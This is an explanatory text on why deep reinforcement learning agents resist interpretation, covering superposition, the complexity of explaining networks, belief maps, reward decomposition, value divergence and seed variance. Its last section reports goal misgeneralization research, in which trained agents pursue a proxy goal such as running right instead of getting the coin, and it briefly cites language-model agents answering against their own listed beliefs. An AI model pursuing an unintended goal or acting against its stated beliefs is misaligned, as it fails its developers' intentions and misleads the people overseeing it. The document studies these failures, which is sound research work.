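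An agent that always chooses S never sees features 1 and 2 together, so its best representation gives those two the same direction and keeps feature 3 separate. With this representation, S earns 0 on average. E earns −0.5 despite its bonus of 0.5, because half the time it brings features 1 and 2 together and the agent can't tell them apart. If the agent chose E and relearned its representation, it would earn 0.5, but it has no incentive to switch because E looks worse as long as it mostly chooses S.

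Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained neural networks with PPO. With a two-dimensional representation, only 4 of the 100 agents that started out preferring S ended up favouring E, while all 100 that started out preferring E still favoured it. With 64 dimensions, every agent learned to favour E. In the two-dimensional networks, which features got mixed up depended on what the agent had preferred early in training, and someone who has only the final weights doesn't know what that was.

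It isn't clear how much superposition there is in a typical lander network, which has 64 units per layer for eight inputs and may have enough units to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues' 64-dimensional agents showed little interference between features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that units can also be mixed because the features' directions don't line up with them, even when there are enough units for every feature. This seems the more likely explanation for small control networks, though it doesn't make the units any easier to read.

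Large robot policies provide more direct evidence. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They tried to label the networks' internal activity with concepts such as "the gripper is about to close", and kept a label only if it still fitted on new runs. In the policy where they compared single neurons with mixtures of neurons found by a separate method, some mixtures ended up with a label but no single neuron did.

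### Pixels, frames and memory

The lander network at least starts from meaningful numbers, but the Atari network starts from 28,224 brightness values, none of which has a stable meaning by itself. In a game like Pong, no single frame contains the ball's speed, so the network has to compute it by comparing frames. The network also applies each first-layer filter at 400 positions in the image, so in a single decision the same weight may multiply part of the ball, part of a paddle and a lot of empty background.

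Kohler and colleagues replaced the pixels with data about objects, which reduces the state in Pong to 20 numbers. This gives the inputs a meaning but doesn't make the hidden units easier to interpret.

Four frames are also too few if the agent needs to remember something from a minute ago. For such tasks, developers can use a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory $m_t$ and updates it at every step from the new state and the old memory:

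$$m_t = f(s_t,\, m_{t-1})$$

The action then depends on the memory, $m_t$, so an agent can act differently in two identical states if different things happened earlier. To work out a decision by hand, a person needs the memory's contents as well as the state and the weights. Without a record of those contents, they would have to recalculate every step since the start of the episode. The numbers in the memory also have no assigned meanings. In an example from Stable Baselines' *Custom Policy Network*, documentation for an earlier version of the library, the actor and the critic share a memory layer with 64 units by default, so the memory may contain information that is useful only for predicting points.

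### How hard it is to answer questions about a network

One could hope to have a computer read the weights and answer questions about the network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation this takes for different kinds of model. It assumes that every input and the output are yes-or-no values. In a simplified lander, for instance, the inputs could include "falling fast" and "tilted left", and the output could be whether to fire the main engine.

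They compared linear formulas, ReLU networks and decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. Their four questions are all about why a model made a particular decision.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear formula | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse the decision? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does a given set of inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
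| Is there a set of at most $k$ inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the rest give a yes? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

*Polynomial time* means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which in practice usually means a fast method exists. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is easy to check. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can be a coNP-complete problem. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

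The first question is easy to answer for a linear formula because each input has a fixed effect. If the formula's answer is yes, we can rank the inputs by how much they contribute to it, change the top $k$ and see whether the answer flips. This doesn't work for a network, where changing one input can alter the effect of another, as in the two-unit example.

Networks can also compute any logical formula. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then $\max(0, 1 - x_1)$ computes "not $x_1$" and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Every logical formula can be built from these two operations, so counting the 0/1 inputs for which a network outputs 1 is as hard as counting the inputs that make a logical formula true.

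The table mostly supports the common belief that trees and linear formulas are easier to interpret than networks. But finding the shortest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for a decision tree. Izza and colleagues' fast method for trees avoids this difficulty by removing conditions until no more can be removed, which doesn't always give the shortest reason. Counting is #P-complete for both linear formulas and networks, although Barceló and colleagues show that a good approximation is easy to compute for linear formulas and, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

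They also showed that, under a further unproved assumption and with a limit on how many digits each weight can have, the first question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. This result doesn't help in choosing between two hidden layers and three.

These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, every method for answering the first question will be slow on some networks. A particular lander network may not be one of them, and trained networks may well be easier than the ones used in the proofs. The four questions also concern single decisions, not the agent's overall strategy. A computer might answer all four in a millisecond even for a network that no person can follow. Barceló and colleagues say they aren't offering the definitive notion of interpretability.

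Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to answer such questions using *formal verification*, in which a program tries to prove a statement about every state within some range. For the lander, a question might be whether the policy pushes the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. They generated 500 random questions per task and reported the times for those where the program proved that no such state exists. For networks with two hidden layers, verification time rose steeply as the width increased from 2 to 16 units.

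Kohler and colleagues describe the rise as exponential and say it confirms a claim by Barceló and colleagues. That overstates the link, because Barceló and colleagues' main theorems place the questions in complexity classes and don't give a growth rate. Random questions may also be easier or harder than the ones a safety engineer would ask. The experiment didn't compare networks with trees, because verifying trees requires different software and the times wouldn't be comparable. Even so, verification becomes much slower in networks well below the size that people normally train. The largest of these networks would have only 484 weights on the lander task, about a tenth as many as the default policy network.

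## What value estimates leave out about the agent's reasons

The network is only one obstacle to explaining an agent's choices. On a task with few enough states, an agent can keep its Q-values in a table instead of a network, as in Q-learning, the older method DQN builds on. Anyone can read such a table, but it explains very little about why an action is good. A Q-value adds up the rewards in each future that could follow the action, then averages over those futures. A Q-value of 150 for firing the lander's main engine could mean that an ordinary landing is nearly certain, or that a superb landing and a poor one are equally likely.

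Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts in state $s_0$ and moves up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, earning nothing. It then moves up or down once more and the episode ends. Moving twice in the same direction earns 2 points, and changing direction earns 1. There is no discounting, so the finished Q-table is:

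| State | Q-value of up | Q-value of down |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | 2 | 2 |
| $s_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 2 |

Both first moves are worth 2, but they lead through different states. Yau and colleagues want to know which future states the agent expects after each action. They use this example to prove that no post-hoc method can find this out when a decision process has several optimal policies (Theorem 1). "Up, up" and "down, down" are both optimal and $V(s_0)$ is 2 either way, so nobody can infer from that value which route the agent expects to follow. Yau and colleagues conclude that developers have to collect this information during training.

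### How much the theorem rules out

The proof shows less than the theorem states, because it covers only a single value, whereas someone explaining a trained agent usually has the whole table. If they also know where each action leads, they can see from the row for $s_1$ that the agent will go up again, so they can work out what follows a first move up. They still can't tell from the table which of the tied actions the agent will take in $s_0$, because that depends on how the program breaks ties.

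A value can be ambiguous even when no actions tie for best, so the assumption about several optimal policies isn't quite right either. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down along a row of four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down is worth 3.52, so down is clearly better. But we can't tell from either number whether the drone expects one large reward or several small ones.

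The Q-table is much less informative to someone who doesn't know where the actions lead. Let $p$ be the probability that moving up from $s_0$ leads to $s_1$ and not to $s_2$. Since both states are worth 2, the Q-value of moving up has to satisfy

$$2 = 2p + 2(1-p)$$

which is true for every $p$. A second reward function can settle the matter. If "up, up" paid 3 points, $s_1$ would be worth 3 and so would moving up from $s_0$. The equation would then be $3 = 3p + 2(1-p)$, and its only solution is $p = 1$. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) develops this idea in general and recovers the transition probabilities from the rewards, the policy and the Q-values, given sufficiently diverse rewards. This could work for agents that learn many goals at once. A DQN agent that learns from a single game score provides only one such equation for each state and action.

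One can also run the trained agent and record what happens. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, trained a taxi agent. Without changing the agent, they then trained separate predictors for events such as refuelling, picking up the passenger and running out of fuel. Each predictor gives the probability of its event at every later step. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi most likely picks up its passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drops them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it refuels first and picks up the passenger at step 18 or later. The agent's threshold for refuelling therefore lies between 9 and 10 units.

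Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact calculations and judged them reliable. The average errors were tiny, but for actions the agent would not choose, the worst error in a drop-off probability, averaged over ten runs, was 0.44. This weakness matters in a method for answering "why this action and not that one?", because such a comparison always includes an action the agent didn't choose.

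So post-hoc methods can describe what a policy will bring about, even though Theorem 1 appears to forbid this. But what will happen can differ from what the agent learned to expect, meaning the futures that went into its estimates. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) makes the same distinction between explaining an outcome and explaining a prediction of that outcome. The outcome and the prediction differ when the agent's training experience was unrepresentative or its learning method was biased, which is when a developer most needs an explanation. Yau and colleagues' theorem is most convincing as a claim about explaining the predictions of agents trained on a single reward.

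### A second table beside the Q-values

Their remedy is to keep another table, $H$, which they call a *belief map*. For each state and action, $H(s,a)$ is a list of how many times the agent can expect to pass through every state-action pair from then on, with later visits discounted just as later rewards are. The learning program updates it whenever it updates the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\right)$$

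$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\right)$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state $s'$, $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the old estimate, and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a list with a 1 at the current state-action pair and 0 everywhere else. The rules differ only in that the first adds a reward and the second adds a count of 1 for the current pair.

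Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5, both tables start at zero, and the agent goes up twice in its first episode. The 2 points raise the Q-value of going up in $s_1$ to 1, but the Q-value of going up in $s_0$ is still 0. When the agent goes up from $s_0$ again in the second episode, the Q-value of that action rises to 0.5. After this update, $H(s_0, \text{up})$ contains 0.75 visits to its own pair, which has a reward of 0, and 0.25 visits to going up in $s_1$, which has a reward of 2. Multiplying the visits by their rewards and adding the results gives 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which equals the Q-value.

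By the end of training, the two first moves still have equal Q-values but their belief maps are different:

| Later step | Points | Expected visits after up from $s_0$ | Expected visits after down from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up in $s_1$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Down in $s_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Up in $s_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Down in $s_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Q-value | | 2 | 2 |

Yau and colleagues' consistency theorem says that this match between the tables always holds. If $R$ is the table of rewards, then

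$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\; R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

for every state and action after every update, provided that both tables start at zero and each state-action pair always pays the same reward. The proof is by induction: both sides are zero at the start, and each update does the same arithmetic to both. The map therefore describes the estimates of a half-trained agent too, including its mistakes.

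They used this to diagnose a bad blackjack player. Two agents, one trained well and the other trained on a small, fixed collection of stored experience, hold cards worth 7 against a dealer's 5 and take another card. The second agent's belief map gives more weight to going bust, which explains why that agent stops drawing cards too early. One card can't take a total of 7 past 21, so the busts must come from later draws. Simulating more hands would not reveal the inflated risk, because the simulator deals cards at the true odds.

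The belief map can differ from a simulation even when neither is faulty. In CartPole, every simulation from the same start follows the same path, but the belief map spreads over many states. This is because the agent sees only which of 162 coarse bins the state falls into, and starts within one bin can lead to quite different futures.

The words "belief" and "intention", which Yau and colleagues use freely, suggest more than the method delivers. The agent never consults $H$ when it acts, so the map is a record of where the estimate came from and not a plan that the agent follows. (There is separate evidence that some networks store plans in their hidden layers.)

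The map is close to the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. As *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) defines it, the representation also counts the expected discounted visits from every state-action pair to every other, and multiplying these counts by the rewards gives the Q-values. Researchers mostly use it to help agents adapt, since the counts for a given policy stay valid when the rewards change. Yau and colleagues instead match the updates of $H$ to those of the learning algorithm, so that the map accounts for that agent's Q-values.

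Both versions get very large. A taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full map needs 9 million numbers. *Successor features* reduce this by counting a few chosen properties of the state instead of individual states. Yau and colleagues propose a similar approach to explanation, based on concepts that people already use. The explanation for a chess program's move could then be that it will probably lead to a pinned knight.

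The consistency theorem fails for deep networks. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the random starting weights, which break the first step of the induction because the two sides no longer start equal. Starting both networks at zero output wouldn't be enough to fix the proof, because a network update changes the outputs for many states at once, rather than one entry as in a table, and nothing makes two separate networks change in matching ways.

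Yau and colleagues' deep CartPole agent used one network of about 68,000 weights for the Q-values and another of about 4 million for the belief map. The second network's outputs have a clear meaning, but they are only estimates. In the taxi task, the deep agent's maps were fuzzier than the tabular agent's but pointed to similar intentions. Yau and colleagues warn that for DQN the map may show the wrong intention and lead people to "correct" something that wasn't the problem.

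### Splitting a value by type of reward

An easier way to keep some of the missing information is to record which kinds of reward make up a Q-value. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named types and learn one Q-function $Q_c$ for each type $c$. The agent adds up the $Q_c$ values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. In the lander task, some types are "shaping" rewards that guide the craft's descent, such as rewards for slowing down and for getting closer to the pad.

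Take the earlier example in which firing the main engine is worth 150 points and doing nothing is worth 50. With invented numbers, and leaving out the rewards for tilt and leg contact, the split could look like this:

| Type of reward | Main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 50 | −20 | +70 |
| Landing bonus | 80 | 20 | +60 |
| Crash penalty | −10 | −60 | +50 |
| Getting closer to the pad | 45 | 120 | −75 |
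| Fuel | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | +100 |

The last column is the explanation. Since a lander can have eight or more types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter version, the *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. The disadvantages total 80, so the 70 points for slowing down are not enough, but slowing down and the landing bonus together give 130. The short explanation also lists the fewest disadvantages that make all of these advantages necessary. In this case it lists only the slower approach to the pad, because its 75 points already exceed the 70 for slowing down alone.

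The explanation is correct only if each $Q_c$ describes the policy the agent follows. An earlier method, hybrid reward architecture (HRA), updates each $Q_c$ as if the agent would then act to maximise only that type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead choose the next action that maximises the sum of the $Q_c$ and use that action to update every $Q_c$. They proved that, when the values are stored in a table, each $Q_c$ converges to the correct values for the optimal policy.

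The difference showed up in a small grid world with gold, treasure and cliffs. The HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Its values for the gold explained why. They were calculated as if the agent could still collect the gold later, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode. The total value alone would have shown only that the agent preferred walking into the wall.

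On the lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used their own method to train an agent that landed safely and consistently. Near the pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated the agent's choices, which surprised them because they expected the crash penalty to matter most there. They also noticed that the HRA agent had large positive values for types of reward that can only be negative. The training software had introduced small positive errors early on, and bootstrapping had amplified them. Nobody would have seen the problem if the values had been combined into a single total.

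Heuillet and colleagues list reward decomposition among their transparent methods, although it leaves the network itself unreadable. The method also can't distinguish between two routes that earn the same kind of reward. If all the points in Yau and colleagues' example came from coins, the difference between up and down would be zero for every type. Yau and colleagues point out that one can combine the two methods by learning a map of future states for each type of reward.

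Someone also has to divide the reward into parts. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it with separate, named parts. *VaDar* (2026) keeps a separate Q-value for each subgoal of a task and weights these values according to which subgoals the agent has completed. This is meant to help the agent learn, but the separate values would also show which subgoal counted in favour of an action.

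Towers and colleagues split the value by time instead. Their network outputs the expected reward at each of the next $N$ steps, plus one number for all expected reward after that. For the drone, going up gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) and going down gives (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81). These numbers add up to the Q-value, but nobody can recover them from the Q-value alone.

They retrained finished DQN agents for three Atari games to produce the longer output, which took about seven hours per run on one graphics processor. The retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals, for example 399 against 387 in *Breakout*, where they expected a reward roughly every 15 steps. Strictly speaking, the explanation applies to the retrained agent. Its Q-values came close to those of the original, but the two agents may expect rewards at different times.

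### Explaining an action by its effects

None of these methods produces the kind of answer a person would give, such as "I built the depot so that I could train more soldiers". In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tried to generate such answers with an *action influence model*, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which others and which action each effect depends on. They drew the graph for the strategy game *StarCraft II* by hand, with nine variables and four actions. During the agent's training, a separate program fitted an equation to each effect, such as how the number of workers and the action "build a supply depot" influence the number of depots.

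To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the first and last links of the chain. For a "why not?" question, it also traces the chain for the alternative action and reports where the two chains differ. If a user asks why the agent did not build barracks, the program's answer is that a supply depot was more desirable because the agent has one depot, the best number according to the model is three, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

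Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people, split into four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the agent playing, with or without explanations, and then predicted its next action in eight new situations. They received 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know". The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, against 8.53 for the group with no explanations and 8.97 for a group told only which variables an action was likely to increase. Both differences were statistically significant. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from watching.

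The explanations didn't clearly increase trust, as ratings of whether the agent was predictable, reliable and safe did not differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was a poor player, the result doesn't count against the explanations, because a good explanation shouldn't make people trust a poor player.

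A more serious concern is that the explanations may not reflect the agent's actual reasons. The equations describe how actions change the game, and the program assumes that the agent is pursuing the goals in the graph. It doesn't use the agent's network or value estimates. If the agent built a depot for some other reason, or because of a quirk in its training, the program would still give the sensible strategic reason. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the fitted equations to predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 95% of the time in *StarCraft II* and 72% in the lander task, but only 57% for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous actions the model can't handle properly.

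The method also depends on the hand-drawn graph. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that the method breaks down in games with many units. Attacking units always damage the enemy base in these games, so an arrow showing that effect adds nothing to what a viewer can already see. They replay a trained agent's games, record quantities such as the number of units of each type, and use these records to estimate which quantities affect which others. Experts still choose the quantities, and the estimates assume that no important one is missing. Because the graph comes from replays, it explains what happens when the agent plays rather than what the agent learned to expect.

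### Policies that output only probabilities

A2C and PPO leave even less to inspect, because the policy network outputs only action probabilities, with no estimate of how good each action would be. Even if the developers keep the critic after training, it gives a single value for the whole state. That value can't show why one action is better than another, and it is as ambiguous as a Q-value.

The critic's estimate can still be informative. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) makes small changes to an observed state and records how the critic's estimate changes. The value the critic gives to food and water depends on how much the agent needs them, and the paper concludes that the critic has formed an implicit model of its world. The test shows what the estimate depends on, but it doesn't separate the different futures that the estimate combines.

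The ways of splitting a Q-value also work for critics. Towers and colleagues give a version of their method for state values. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025), the critic has one output for each type of reward, and the algorithm calculates a separate advantage for each:

$$\delta_t^{(k)} = r_t^{(k)} + \gamma V^{(k)}(s_{t+1}) - V^{(k)}(s_t)$$

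This is the one-step version for reward type $k$. It could show that an action made a robot faster but less balanced. The paper uses the separate advantages to stop lower-priority goals from interfering with higher-priority ones. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) also gives its critic one output for the overall task and one for grasping, to speed up learning. Neither paper uses its separate estimates to explain the robot's actions.

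Such an explanation would be weaker for PPO than for DQN. A decomposed DQN agent chooses actions by the sum of its component value estimates, so those estimates fully account for its choice. A PPO policy's action probabilities result from many past updates, each based on the critic at the time. The final critic may favour an action that the policy rarely takes. Its separate outputs show what training rewarded towards the end, which isn't necessarily what determines the action now.

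Developers can train agents built on language models to write down their expectations. In *ANTE* (2026), a coding agent must predict, before each step, whether its command will run and whether the test it is working on will pass. Training corrects these predictions against what happens, while a policy-gradient method in the same family as A2C trains the agent's reasoning and actions.

This leaves a written record of what the agent predicted, but no theorem like Yau and colleagues' consistency theorem guarantees that the prediction was related to the action. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tested agents that list the answers they still consider possible at each turn. In one group of tasks, when an agent without special training gave its final answer too early, its list usually still contained several possibilities.

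## Why the training procedure does not reveal what was learned

Even if neither the weights nor the value estimates explain an agent, its training procedure might, but only if it has what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency. Least-squares regression has this property because the data and the error formula determine the coefficients.

Much less is fixed before training in deep RL than in supervised learning. A network that learns from labelled examples also starts from random weights, but its examples and answers stay the same throughout training. A deep RL agent collects its own data, so a policy that starts to hover instead of landing will learn mostly from examples of hovering. DQN's targets depend on its own estimates, so they change along with the network. Chance affects the exploratory actions and often the environment, as well as the starting weights.

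### How value estimates can run away

Training may not settle on any answer. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, using an example with two states and a single weight, $w$. The estimated value is $w$ in the first state and $2w$ in the second. The first state leads to the second, which always leads back to itself in the version in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Every reward is 0, so the right answer is $w = 0$.

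Suppose $w$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The target for the first state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, but its estimate is only 1, so the update raises $w$. This also raises the value of the second state, and with it the next target. If the program updates only the first state, each update changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\gamma \cdot 2w - w = 0.98w$$

With a step size of 0.1, $w$ passes 11,000 after 100 updates.

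Updates to the second state shrink $w$, because the target, 0.99 × 2$w$, is slightly below the estimate, 2$w$. But they change $w$ only in proportion to −0.04$w$, so $w$ shrinks overall only if the program updates the second state about 25 times as often as the first. An agent that learned from each step as it happened would do this, since it passes through the first state once and then stays in the second. This is *on-policy* learning, in which the training data come from the policy the agent is learning about. In *off-policy* learning, the data come from some other policy or mixture of policies.

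The estimates diverge only when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the *deadly triad*. Function approximation makes the states share weights. If each state had its own table entry instead, raising the first state's value would not change the second's. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, 0, and every update would shrink $w$. With on-policy data, the second state's updates would outweigh the first's and prevent the divergence.

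This example contains no neural network, so non-linearity isn't necessary for divergence. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that on-policy bootstrapping with a linear formula converges to a good estimate. That guarantee doesn't extend to non-linear networks, and *Learning to Play* cites a case in which on-policy training diverged. The overview attributes the problem to bootstrapping, which usually doesn't minimise a fixed error. In linear regression, the error surface is a bowl with a fixed lowest point, but in bootstrapping the surface changes with every update.

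| Algorithm | Function approximation | Bootstrapping | Off-policy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | yes | yes | yes, it replays steps from older policies |
| A2C | yes | yes, in the critic and the advantages | no |
| PPO | yes | yes, in the critic and the advantages | slightly, it makes several passes over each batch |

DQN therefore has all three ingredients, yet it learned to play many Atari games. To find out how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 of these games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, with three runs of about 20 million frames for each. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so any Q-value estimate above 100 had to be wrong.

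When the targets came from the network being trained instead of an older copy, estimates exceeded 100 in 61% of runs. The share was 94% with one step of real reward in the target and 21% with ten. Estimates often passed a million, but they typically fell back below 100, and none grew without limit. Variants that used an older copy, as standard DQN does, were the most stable, although in the two-state example the copy only slows the divergence.

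Without the older copy, excessive estimates occurred in 67% of runs with larger networks and 53% of runs with small ones. The researchers had expected larger networks to be more stable, because they can keep the values of different states further apart.

Theory gives stronger guarantees for simple cases. Q-learning with a table instead of a network converges to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks suitably. For networks, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2023 proof that DQN's estimates converge to the true Q-values under certain conditions, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of stored steps, $N$, grows. One condition is that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the true Q-values, which nobody can check for a new game. *Simplifying Deep Temporal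 Difference Learning* (2024) analyses why two common techniques, rescaling the activity within each layer and penalising large weights, stabilise bootstrapping. The paper's algorithm uses both and needs neither a target network nor a large store of past steps.

### The same program with a different seed

A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it determines things like the starting weights and the exploratory actions. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with identical settings but different seeds. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), PPO's predecessor. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two average curves differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

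Both groups came from the same algorithm, so the test result was a false positive. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues don't report how they chose theirs, so the p-value shouldn't be taken at face value. The experiment still shows that an average over five runs can be very misleading, and some papers at the time used fewer.

The spread between seeds also depends on the task. With five seeds, the 95% confidence interval for PPO's average score ran from 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah, but only from 2,589 to 2,847 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 analysis of Atari results in which comparisons based on five runs per game made a useless change look beneficial about half the time.

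Training can still be repeatable. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) isolates the sources of randomness in a training run, and a program that controls all of them will produce the same network every time. This helps with debugging because a developer can change one thing and know that any difference comes from that change. But to find out what a given random seed will produce, someone still has to run the training with that seed and examine the agent.

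### What the pseudocode leaves out

Programs that implement the same algorithm can also give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ran three published versions of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Network size mattered too. With everything else the same, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper when the policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, but 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units.

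In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the causes of such differences in the standard PPO code. They found nine features that the original PPO paper barely describes or leaves out. For example, the code divides rewards by a running measure of their spread, cuts off extreme observations, and on some tasks shrinks the updates as training goes on. They then trained PPO and TRPO with and without such features on three simulated robots, averaging over at least 80 agents each time.

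| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without extras | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO with extras but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, adding the extras to either algorithm made more difference than switching algorithms. The result on Humanoid is less clear, since the extras added 444 points to TRPO but only 132 to PPO. The comparison also somewhat favours TRPO, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras but gave PPO the standard ones.

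The last row is surprising, given that Schulman and colleagues' agents did worse than random without a limit on updates. Without clipping, Engstrom and colleagues' agents did somewhat worse on Walker2d and about as well on the other two tasks. They had tuned the other settings for this version, and on Walker2d the resulting learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was less than a fifth of standard PPO's. The lower rate probably limited updates in much the same way that clipping would have.

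Clipping also doesn't limit the policy in the way its formula suggests. Before the first update on a batch, the old and new policies are identical, so every probability ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. That update can move a ratio well past the limit of 1.2, where the objective is flat and so has no gradient to bring the ratio back. Engstrom and colleagues measured the largest ratios during training and found that they consistently exceeded the limit. Someone who understood every line of PPO's pseudocode could easily have predicted that the ratios would stay within it.

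Faults of this kind may be useful for testing explanations. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites the PPO results in support of a planned benchmark of small, mundane bugs. A language model will try to repair broken agents with the help of different explanation methods. In one case, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99.

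### The same reward and a different goal

Even if the training procedure were perfectly reliable, we couldn't tell from it how the agent would behave in situations that didn't come up in training. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train an agent from the game's pixels for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was at the far right of every level, next to a wall.

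Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. The reward itself was correct, since the agent always received it for reaching the coin.

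*CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can get it without seeking it. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

A proof of convergence wouldn't have predicted this. Going to the coin and going to the right end earn the same return in the training levels, so both policies are optimal, and the proof doesn't determine which one the agent will learn. More varied levels can teach the agent to go to the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level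 was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

"Go to the right end" is only a guess at what the agent learned. The agent could have been heading for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "move right". But the critic gave the highest value to states just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic had learned something different from the policy, which is a further reason not to explain a PPO agent's actions by its critic.

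The goal an agent learns can also differ from the intended one when the proxy isn't a location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the spare keys earned no reward. Similarly, a Pong agent tracked the wrong object on the screen.

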